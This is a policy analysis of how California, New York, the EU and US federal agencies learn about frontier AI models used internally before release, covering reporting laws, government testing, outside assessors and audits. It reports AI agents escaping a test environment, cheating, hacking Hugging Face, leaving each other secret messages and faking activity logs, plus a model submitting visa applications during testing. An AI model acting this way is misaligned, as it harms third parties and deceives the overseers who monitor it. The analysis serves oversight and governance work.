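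A large developer must send the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes the website for submitting these summaries confidentially. They are due every three months by default, but the developer can choose "another reasonable schedule" by informing the state in writing.

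The law sets no minimum for these assessments. It doesn't list the tests a developer must run or require the summary to name every internal model. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that this kind of reporting duty gives companies a reason to skip assessments or do them less thoroughly. SB 53 limits this somewhat by requiring large developers to describe in a framework how they assess internal risks and then follow it, but they write the framework themselves.

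Timing is also vague. The framework must cover how the developer reviews its risk assessments when deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". New York's law uses the same phrase, and neither law defines "extensively". Kwon and Casper suggest that it could depend on how long or how much staff use a model, how closely engineers have integrated it with other systems, or how far the company relies on its output. Under these tests, extensive use of Mythos Preview might have started on quite different dates. Anthropic gave staff access on February 24, but a developer in its position could argue that extensive use began only weeks later, when staff were relying on the model for much of their work.

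Kwon and Casper treat "extensively" as the threshold at which the state laws' duties on internal models begin, which seems too broad. The word affects when a developer must conduct its own review, but the requirement to send summaries covers any "internal use". A company can't withhold an assessment from the state just because only a few employees have tried the model.

An earlier version of the bill would have required more disclosure. An analysis from the California State Assembly lists amendments that removed assessments of internal models from the public disclosure requirements, limited some categories of reportable incidents to those that cause actual harm, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

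The summaries are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report with anonymized information about incidents, but it doesn't have to publish even the number of summaries it has received. Outside researchers could count missing drug trial results because the registers were public, but they have no way to count missing summaries. At a hearing in August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", Mission Local reported. Officials can see whether a company they know the law covers has sent a summary, but they can't tell from the summary whether it's accurate, and the law gives them no power to inspect the company's models.

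### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025, after negotiating changes that the legislature still had to pass. She signed the amendment making those changes on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Wiley. Developers therefore did not have to file anything under it in 2026.

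The amendment to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* replaced the original text with one very similar to California's law. The new text has the same computation and revenue thresholds and the same definition of catastrophic risk, but a few differences give officials more power.

New York requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with a new office in its Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement gives the company's names and addresses, its main owners if it is privately held, and three contacts for officials. The company must renew it every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially. The office publishes a list of the companies that have filed, so a competitor or journalist could notice if a company hasn't. A company that doesn't file risks a penalty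 of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is trivial for a business with more than $500 million in revenue.

New York also expects summaries of internal risk every three months, and a developer needs the office's agreement to use a different schedule. New York's office can require more reporting by rule, so it could in principle ask for a list of internal models or specify what a summary must contain. California's law doesn't give its Office of Emergency Services such a general power.

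The laws also differ on sharing summaries. New York's office can pass them to other government bodies. California's law expressly lets officials share incident reports with the federal government, but that provision doesn't mention summaries of internal risk. Arnold and Llerena object to restrictions like this because federal agencies would lead the response to a national security threat, and a state office may lack the expertise to recognize one.

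New York's law applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. If a developer trained a model in Texas and let only its staff in San Francisco use it, the law might not apply to that model until the developer released it.

### What counted as an incident in 2026

Incident reports are supposed to reach the government faster than summaries. California's law gives a developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it. New York's will give a developer 72 hours from deciding that one has occurred, or from learning enough to reasonably believe so. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours and let the developer report to an appropriate authority, such as the police.

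The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which involved an unreleased OpenAI model, was an early test of how much these laws cover. Arnold and Llerena compared it with the definition of a critical safety incident that California, New York and Illinois share. Three of the definition's four categories require harm, such as an injury, and nobody was hurt. The other covers a model that uses deception against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must also demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk and occur outside a test designed to provoke it.

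Arnold and Llerena thought it was arguable whether each condition was met. The models had escaped their test environment and cheated, but it wasn't clear in July whether they had tried to hide this. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills, but apparently hadn't intended to provoke an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena considered the requirement of higher catastrophic risk the hardest to meet, since the break-in did limited financial damage and fell far short of causing mass casualties.

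Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold". Later that month, METR reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. That strengthens the argument that the models deceived OpenAI and that the law therefore required a report. Snow may have been right, since the condition about catastrophic risk could still exclude the incident, but he answered before some of the most relevant evidence was public.

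Arnold and Llerena think the definition is backwards, because a developer often can't know whether an incident involved deception or revealed a greater danger until somebody has investigated it, and officials need a report to know there is something to investigate. They would require reports of surprising events that show advanced hacking or biological abilities, or a security failure, even if no one has been harmed. Model theft and loss of control would always have to be reported.

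Even a report under the existing laws wouldn't contain much. The official forms require only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. Officials wouldn't necessarily learn how secure the test environment was, what instructions the models had, or whether there had been earlier warnings. Information about warnings would have been especially useful, because OpenAI's monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity two weeks before the break-in. Arnold and Llerena therefore want agencies to have investigative powers as well. A short notice could come first and the details later, so that staff can concentrate on stopping the attack.

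If the threshold for reporting were lower, a small state office could struggle to find the important reports among thousands of trivial ones, because developers run an enormous number of tests in which models often cheat or misbehave in minor ways. The office would need a way to sort the reports, and developers would have to spend time on paperwork for events that turned out to be harmless. The extra work seems justified if it means hearing about a case like Hugging Face, provided that the first notice is short.

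OpenAI disclosed the break-in anyway, and its leaders then called for a stronger SB 53, as Mission Local reported. In August the company said it had paused some internal work on its Astra model, which had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks, according to Fortune (2026). Reaching such a threshold isn't an incident under California's law, so an official who relied on incident reports would not have learned about it.

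In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new safety rules that revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation that month and then served OpenAI with a subpoena, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. On November 16 he sued the company, alleging that its lack of safeguards had led to the break-in, as CalMatters reported in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). A subpoena can get officials far more information than a quarterly summary, but Bonta knew whom to investigate because OpenAI had identified itself.

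Two days after the lawsuit, the Governor of California announced next steps on mandatory standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). In December, Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, a bill that would build on SB 53. According to Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026), another new bill, SB 27, would make developers wait before using a new model for AI research. SB 27 would therefore regulate internal use directly rather than only requiring reports about it.

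A more favorable view of SB 53 is that it was meant as a first step. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says the law is meant to produce evidence for later policies, and that California must still ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. By that standard, the summer's events were useful because they showed legislators what the definition leaves out. But most of the evidence came from voluntary disclosures and outside investigators, not from reports under SB 53.

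A federal law could also displace the state ones. SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law preempts it, and both California and New York can let developers follow an equivalent federal rule on incident reports instead of their own. In September 2026, the United States had no comprehensive federal law on AI, according to Mission Local.

### Whether EU law covers a model that is never sold

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it. Companies plan their computing budgets in advance, so a provider could know before training ends that a model will reach the threshold, and the Commission could be notified months before a release.

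The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, adds duties throughout a model's life. Kwon and Casper explain that signatories must assess risks during development, and again when the model passes certain thresholds for training computation, computation used to answer questions, or access to tools. They must also report serious incidents, such as major cybersecurity breaches, even if the model is never sold.

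The most informative document, the model report, contains detailed test results and describes the model's capabilities. It is due when the developer places the model on the market. Until then, officials mainly have the developer's safety framework, which the code calls a "high-level description" of its procedures. According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, the model report must also describe how the developer has used the model, including to build other models. European officials may learn a lot about a model's internal use, but only once the model is about to go on sale. They might never get a full report on a model like Mythos Preview, which its developer didn't plan to sell generally, unless supplying it to selected partners in Europe counts as placing it on the market.

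Lawyers can read the Act in two ways when a company never sells a model. On the narrow reading, the Act doesn't apply, because its article on scope mentions general-purpose models only in connection with "placing on the market", and a company that keeps a model to itself hasn't done that.

Kwon and Casper favor a broader reading, which depends on the Act's distinction between a model and an AI system. A system is roughly a model together with the software and tools that let people use it. The Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its "own use". Under Recital 97, a paragraph of the Act's preamble, a model should count as placed on the market when its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Staff rarely use a model on its own, because engineers normally connect it to files, tools and company computers, which would make it part of a system.

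The same recital also supports the narrow reading, because it says the duties on models shouldn't apply to purely internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service and don't affect people's rights. But it then says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. A developer could quote the first statement and the Commission the second. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but recitals don't create duties by themselves, so neither side can be sure of winning.

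It's also unclear whether the exceptions for research apply. One covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service, and another covers systems built and used solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper argue that using a model to speed up commercial AI development fits neither. That is plausible for a model that writes much of a company's production code, but less clear for one that a small team tries out on experimental tasks.

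The broader reading probably fits the Act's purpose better, since a model can be dangerous even if its owner doesn't sell it. But even that reading may require some use in the EU. If only staff in California use a model, European officials would have a weaker claim to authority over it.

### A proposed federal law, and the penalties compared

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the Hawley and Blumenthal bill, would require companies to give officials a model's code and weights, not just a summary, so that experts at the Department of Energy could run their own tests. The requirement would apply to any company developing an advanced system "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", whether or not it had released the system.

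Kwon and Casper think a model that only automates a company's own research would arguably meet that condition, but the company could dispute it. Officials would also have to know whom to ask.

| Regime | Whom it covers | What officials get about internal models | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those with over $500 million in revenue | Summaries every three months or on the developer's own schedule; incidents within 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation |
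| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same, if active in New York | Summaries every three months or on an agreed schedule; incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Providers of models presumed to pose systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations | Notification, a safety framework and serious incidents, if the law applies | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
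| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (proposed) | Developers above 10²⁶ operations | Code, training data and weights on request | At least $1 million a day |

For a developer with a turnover of $30 billion, the maximum fine would be $900 million in the EU, compared with $1 million for one violation of California's law. If the chance of detection were 10%, the EU's maximum would deter a purely profit-seeking company from concealment worth up to $90 million, and California's from concealment worth up to $100,000. For a short period of internal use, the federal bill's penalty would fall between the two, at $42 million or more for six weeks. Several violations of California's law would raise the total fine, but it would still be far below the EU's maximum.

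These figures are maximums, and a regulator may impose much less. In California and New York, a statement doesn't count as false or misleading if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. This protects developers who make honest mistakes, but it also means the attorney general would need evidence of what the company knew, and most of that evidence is inside the company. California requires developers to keep the unredacted versions of their public documents for five years, so a lawsuit could uncover some of it.

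### How often a quarterly report would arrive in time

Suppose a developer reports every 90 days and uses a new model internally for 42 days before announcing it. Maheshwari, O’Brien and colleagues, in *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*, note that Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least that long. If internal use starts on a random day of the reporting cycle, a report falls due before the announcement only if the start comes within the last 42 days of the cycle. The chance of that is

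42 / 90 ≈ 47%.

So more often than not, the announcement would come before any report was due. If internal use lasted 60 days, the chance that a report date fell within that period would rise to 60/90, or 67%. Only a model that stayed internal for at least 90 days would be certain to overlap with a report date.

Officials also need time to act on a report. When a report date falls within the 42 days, it comes an average of 21 days before the announcement. If cases in which no report is due count as zero days, officials get an average of about 10 days' notice, because 47% of 21 is 9.8. With 60 days of internal use, that average rises to 20 days.

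If Anthropic had been required to report at the end of each calendar quarter, a report would have been due on March 31, 35 days after staff got Mythos Preview and a week before the announcement. But the public had already learned of the model from a leak on March 26.

A developer can choose its starting date. If it gave its staff a new model the day after a report, it could use the model for almost three months before the next report. California lets developers specify their own schedule, so a company could propose to report every 180 days. If the state accepted that as reasonable, the chance that a report would fall within a randomly timed 42-day period would drop to 23%. New York's office could refuse such a schedule.

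Even a report that arrives in time may not describe the new model. The laws require a summary of any assessment, so if staff haven't finished assessing the model, its risks may not appear until the next report. The calculation therefore gives an upper limit on how well a 90-day schedule works when starting dates are random.

More frequent reports would help. If they were due every 30 days, one would always fall within a 42-day period, and officials would have an average of 27 days' notice. Maheshwari and colleagues propose instead that a developer write a risk report whenever it deploys a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. If the developer sent officials that report on the first day, they would have the full 42 days' notice. Anthropic already held a 24-hour review before giving staff Mythos Preview, so it could presumably have sent a short account of the result with little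 extra work. The developer would still decide which models were substantially more capable, so a regular report would remain useful as a backup.

### Choosing the trigger

Reporting duties triggered by a model's release are the easiest to enforce because everyone can see a release. They also give developers a reason not to release a model. If a company has to publish test results when it sells a model but not when it uses the model to write its own code, the law makes selling slightly less attractive. The company may also prefer not to reveal embarrassing results.

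For most models this incentive is probably weak. Frontier developers already publish system cards, which count as compliance under SB 53, so the extra cost is tiny compared with the revenue from a popular model. The incentive would be stronger for a model that was expensive to run and mainly useful for AI research, because its developer would gain less from selling it. A law that delayed sales for months would also strengthen it. Even a weak incentive is undesirable, because it encourages developers to keep models internal, where outsiders know least about them. Lawmakers can remove most of the incentive by requiring a confidential report on internal models that is about as demanding as the one for models on sale.

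Periodic reports avoid this problem because they are due whether or not the company releases anything, and officials can easily tell when one is late. Arnold and Llerena add that periodic reports reduce the temptation to rush assessments just before a launch, a concern that METR has raised. The main weakness is that a company can develop and retire a model between reports.

A capability, such as the ability to carry out a serious cyberattack, is the reporting trigger closest to what regulators care about. But the developer is usually the first to find out whether a model has that capability, and only by testing, so this trigger also gives a company a reason to test less.

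The amount of computation used in training is much easier to measure, and a developer knows it in advance, so it is a good trigger for an early notice. But, as with a register of training runs, regulators would learn little from it about what the model can do or when staff start using it.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating companies rather than individual models, with a trigger such as $1 billion a year in spending on AI research and development. Regulators already supervise banks this way, overseeing the whole institution and not just each loan. A company's security, staff and internal decisions affect many models at once, and some of the most important risks may come from how the company uses several models together.

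This approach suits unreleased models well because the company would already be covered, so officials wouldn't need to decide which of several constantly changing versions had crossed a threshold. A spending trigger would also catch a rich company with no products, which a revenue trigger like California's would miss. However, it could burden a company that spends heavily on fairly safe AI, and it would miss a small developer that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model. The law would also still have to say what a company must report and when, since the trigger determines only who has to report.

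A reporting law would probably work best if it combined several approaches. The law could cover companies based on their spending or computation. Those companies could report confidentially every month or quarter, and also when they start using a much more capable model internally. They could still report publicly when they release the model. California and New York already have parts of this, but they don't require a report when internal use starts, and their revenue test makes coverage depend on sales.

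### Proposals for what to disclose

None of these laws specifies in much detail what a good report on internal use should contain. Maheshwari and colleagues offer a single standard that a company could use for California, New York and the EU instead of writing three different reports. They suggest concentrating on the most capable or riskiest internal model, so staff wouldn't need to document every experiment.

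*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* proposes a more detailed list. It would cover any model that does work shaping the developer's research or infrastructure, even if customers can also use it. This is sensible because a public model can become much more powerful when a company gives it access to training code. The list has four parts:

- Capabilities: how the model is related to public ones, how it scores on a few tests relevant to automating AI research, and what share of the company's internal computation it uses.
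- Usage: what tasks it does, how long it works without human direction, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.
- Safety measures: how the company monitors the model, and whether staff have tried to make it fool the monitors.
- Governance: which uses the company bans, who has access, and how it responds to worrying behavior.

Answers to some of these questions would be more useful to officials than a general statement that the risk is low. If a company reported that human experts reviewed 90% of changes to its training process in January and 20% in June, officials would have a specific reason to ask why. Numbers also make it easier to compare companies that count in the same way. Test scores are likely to become less informative, because the best models already do extremely well on some of the tests the paper recommends.

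The paper acknowledges that disclosure has drawbacks. Reporting how a company divides its computers between products and research could reveal its strategy, and details of a model's origins could alert competitors to a new training run long before release. The paper suggests giving such information to regulators first and publishing it after a short delay, or publishing broad figures instead of exact ones. Companies would lose little from that, but a delayed public report would do less to warn people outside the government.

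Security is a harder problem because a precise description of a company's monitoring could help a thief, a dishonest employee or the model itself get around it. The paper therefore proposes limiting public reports to summaries and sending sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders through secure channels. Maheshwari and colleagues similarly reserve most information about insider threats for regulators. But a state office that collects the details of every major developer's defenses would become an attractive target, so it should probably collect only what its staff can protect and use.

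Disclosure could also intensify competition. If a developer announced that it had moved much of its computing power from customers to internal research, rivals might conclude that its new model was unusually good at AI research and shift their own computing power too. As with the public warnings in Ding's model, a confidential report would reduce this effect, but the public would then see less of the information most relevant to how fast AI is advancing.

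Finally, companies may not want regulators to know about practices that look bad. The paper concedes that confidentiality can't remove this concern, but argues that developers benefit from finding such problems before they grow. That may persuade a careful developer, but one that expects an embarrassing answer to lead to an investigation has a reason to answer vaguely. Officials would then need access to the model or the staff to find out more.

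## Government testing, outside assessors and whistleblowers

An official who doubts a developer's report can test the model, send someone into the company, or listen to people who already work there. In 2026 the US government mostly tried testing. Its main scheme comes from *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on June 2, a few weeks after the White House had considered drug-style approval of AI models. The order describes a voluntary procedure aimed at one danger, hacking.

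### Executive Order 14409

The order gave several agencies, including the Treasury and the NSA, 60 days to design the procedure. They had to develop a classified set of tests of how good AI models are at cyberattacks, and choose the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model reaches that threshold, after consulting other officials. The developer can then let the government use the model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners". Officials can also help choose those partners.

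Officials could learn much more from testing a model themselves than from reading a quarterly summary. Keeping the tests secret makes it harder for a developer to train a model to do well on them, or to do badly when a low score suits the developer.

But every step depends on the developer's cooperation. A company may, but need not, ask whether a model "under development" counts as covered, and the NSA can't run its benchmark on a model it doesn't have. The order authorizes no mandatory licensing or preclearance, so a company can ignore the procedure and release its model without violating the order.

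The 30 days are a maximum, so a company that gives the government its model one day before its partners get it has still followed the text. Giving the government the full 30 days could also be difficult. Suppose Anthropic's partners got Mythos Preview on March 17, three weeks before the April announcement. A 30-day test would have had to start on February 15, nine days before Anthropic's own staff got their first version. Anthropic would have had to give the government an unfinished model, make its partners wait, or offer a shorter test.

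It's unclear how the order applies to a model that a company never intends to release. Access is supposed to come before a planned release to partners, so a model with no planned release has no deadline for access. The passage about models under development doesn't mention release, so a developer could choose to show the NSA an internal model. A careful company might do so, but a company keeping a dangerous model secret, the kind officials would most like to hear from, has no reason to. The benchmark is also narrow, so the NSA would have no grounds to call a model covered if it were mediocre at hacking but very good at designing its successor.

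The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch mistakes. It recommends that the Defense Department bring in federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centers already have secure premises and don't depend on developers for money. Agencies would still make the final decision. Independent assessment would probably improve the tests but slow them somewhat, and it wouldn't help the NSA discover a model nobody had submitted.

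### The June export controls and the unpublished framework

The government could stop a release through export controls, a power that wasn't in the order. In June the Commerce Department used them to restrict Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. In the Fortune article *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Forlini (2026) reported that this effectively took both models off the market, and that officials then worked with Anthropic to strengthen security before the models became available again. The government also worked closely with OpenAI before GPT-5.6 came out on July 9. On July 21 Google said it had given officials its 3.5 Flash Cyber model ahead of release.

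The other companies may have cooperated partly because they had seen what happened to Anthropic, but Google had agreed to government testing in May, before the controls.

Export controls work best against a model on sale. A ban on supplying foreigners is very costly for a company with customers around the world, but it wouldn't reduce sales of a model that the company uses only for its own research. American export rules can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign employee as an export, so a similar ban might still disrupt internal use at a company with many foreign researchers. But officials would first have to know that the model existed.

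The agencies finished designing the voluntary framework on August 1. Two days later a White House official confirmed that it was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. On August 4 the White House went over the framework with companies including Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, but did not plan to make it public. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations complained of "secret, voluntary rules", Forlini reported.

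The framework was still unpublished as of September 10 (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) adds that the White House had left most smaller and open-source developers out of the preview, although Forlini's sources said some smaller companies were at the August meeting. Large companies that have seen the framework can plan for it, while companies that haven't seen it can't easily tell whether their next model would be covered or how long a review might take.

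On September 1 the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four federal offices, including the Commerce Department and the White House Office of the National Cyber Director. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that the group had asked in August for information about the framework, the participating companies and the legal authority behind it. Protect Democracy argues that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products. The order gives officials no such power, but the June controls make the complaint credible.

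The two sides reached an agreement in September, but around the start of November the administration declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. There may be good reasons to keep the hacking tests secret, but it's hard to see how knowing the scheme's legal basis or which companies take part would help an attacker. Without the list of companies, outsiders can't tell whether a developer that says nothing about a government review has had one.

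### What CAISI and the UK AISI can test

Federal testing began well before the order. On May 5 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which followed earlier ones with other developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards, so its staff can measure capabilities that the safeguards would block. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part.

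The announcement shows that officials have tested some unreleased models, which is more than a regulator could learn from satellite images or system cards. But the agreements also cover models already on sale, and NIST didn't say how many of the tested models were unreleased or whether any test had changed a company's plans. With about 30 employees, CAISI can't have studied all 40 in great depth. Its count also doesn't show how many models its staff never heard about.

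The order then put the NSA in charge of designations and gave NIST, CAISI's parent agency, only a consulting role. A developer may now have to deal with one office under its testing agreement and another under the order.

UK AISI is in a more precarious position because the leading developers it tests are American. Koopman reported in *White House tells AI giants to hold models back* (City AM, September 25, 2026) that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. A senior US official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model, explaining that "they're American companies".

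Anthropic appeared to have complied already. It hadn't given UK AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, and said that access was initially limited to US organizations. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model. UK AISI still had some access, though. Its director said it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

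The request was odd because the two governments had been working together closely. In July, UK AISI and CAISI had jointly examined Kimi K3, a Chinese model. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results from ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a complete attack.

By October 11 the Trump administration had reportedly decided to let American developers share models with UK AISI before release again. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) carried a Reuters account of the story, which came from the Telegraph. The White House and the companies had not yet commented. UK AISI's access is useful because a second tester may try something the first didn't, and its own tests had uncovered an incident with Mythos 5 that summer. If the story is right, British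 officials lost some of their early access and regained it within weeks without any change in British law, and a regulator in this position can't count on seeing the next model before release.

### The September joint commitment

At the end of September, President Trump met AI executives and announced a *Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities*. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). They promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether the models behave as their developers intend). They also promised to give the staff who oversee models enough authority to stop the models from breaking into systems. Outside evaluators would assess the companies, and an independent committee of each board would review reports on the company's controls.

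The White House announced no way to enforce any of this. Trump called the commitment "morally binding" and praised the developers' self-policing. He also said the models are so complex that it's very hard for outsiders to get into them. Duball notes that he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse, but left out the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). That omission may matter because the FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers. A broken public promise might give it a case, but it would still have to find out about the breach.

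The government took a stricter tone on October 9, when the president's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers that they must report security incidents. It also wanted companies to fix such problems immediately. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) cites a State Department spokesman who said the immediate cause was an Anthropic model that submitted visa applications during testing.

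The task force held its first official meeting on October 15, starting a 120-day period, ending on February 12, 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". Emil Michael, a defense official, is to build a reporting system that gives the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. But attendees didn't discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting, so it's unclear what a company would lose by reporting late, unless officials again used something like export controls.

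Boards may learn more than officials under the joint commitment, so it matters who informs them. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes internal auditors, who work for the company but report directly to its board. In principle they can see everything, including how staff use unreleased models. Their obvious weakness is that the company employs or pays them. Major models were coming out about every 110 days, so a team that examined one model a year would miss roughly two out of three. Gomez and colleagues think audits of how a company makes decisions stay accurate for longer than audits of a particular model, and suggest doing both.

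### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

At the end of 2025, outside assessors mostly tested particular abilities and safeguards. Gomez and colleagues observed that these assessors largely could not assess the risks from using frontier models internally before release. OpenAI was already inviting outsiders to test its models and check its safety claims, as it described in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

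METR got more access in early 2026, in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents working inside AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models at the time, including the models' raw reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers February 16 to March 16, and Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview on February 24. An assessor with this kind of access could therefore have known about such a model a month before the leak. A regulator would have learned of it only if the assessor were free to tell, which usually depends on the company's terms.

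The terms outside assessors work under can be restrictive. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR had access to a version without safeguards and to the model's raw reasoning. But it worked under a standard nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the published account. Readers of such a report can't be sure what it would have contained without those restrictions.

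Two arrangements in the autumn gave assessors more freedom. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR staff now had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study AI models.

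Anthropic's arrangement seems better suited to discovering something unexpected, because someone with an employee's access can come across a project that nobody mentioned. OpenAI brought in more organizations, so they are less likely to all miss the same problem, but each works within an agreed scope. An assessor asked to study how a model reasons may never learn how staff use it to train the next one. How much these assessors can discover depends largely on how broadly OpenAI draws each scope.

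OpenAI's assessors publish independently, but the company can redact confidential information and ask for delays. A delay could matter more than a redaction. If an assessor finds a problem in a model's first week of internal use and publishes eight weeks later, staff may already have moved on to another model. A delay can be reasonable, for example when the company hasn't yet fixed a security flaw. It would help if assessors could tell a regulator in confidence during the delay, but a right to publish doesn't by itself give them a way to do that.

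METR already has a partial remedy for redactions. It stated in its pilot report that, except where noted, the companies had not removed anything important to the report's conclusions. Readers can then judge how much weight to give the public version without seeing the redacted material.

Anthropic compared METR's staff with resident bank examiners, the government officials who work inside large banks. The two have similar access, but bank examiners have more authority. A bank can't decline to have them, and their agency can order it to change its practices. METR's staff can tell the public about a problem, but they can't order anyone to fix it.

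### What METR's access revealed

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the best available test of whether access to non-public evidence makes a difference. For its spring review of Anthropic's February report, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to indicate wherever this evidence influenced its conclusions. In May, METR (2026) published its original and updated reviews, explained the differences between them, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

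Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, or pursuing aims that their developer didn't intend. In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do that much harm. METR gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

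METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. So a regulator who read only the public report would have got the overall level of risk about right, by METR's best guess, but would have trusted the monitoring too much.

An official deciding how soon to ask again would want to know why the risk is low. If it is low because the models can't do much harm, the conclusion may stop being true when the company trains a better one, whereas good safeguards might keep the risk low through several new models.

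METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Access let METR see how good the company's evidence was, but couldn't provide evidence that didn't exist. It is still useful to know that the evidence is limited, and a company would be tempted to say little about this in its own report.

### How much an audit can prove

Officials learn little from hearing that an outsider has audited a company unless they know what the auditor could see. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this explicit.

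| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of one model and a few internal documents | Anything the company deliberately hides | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; samples of training logs, computing records and interviews across the company | Hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
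| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models and authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception or compromised chips | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

At the limited level, auditors mostly accept what the company tells them. They might report that they tested a model for three weeks and found no evidence that it could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At the moderate level, they repeat some of the company's tests and check that the model they examined is the one the company uses, so they can catch carelessness and cherry-picked results. Neither level would reliably reveal a model the company chose not to mention.

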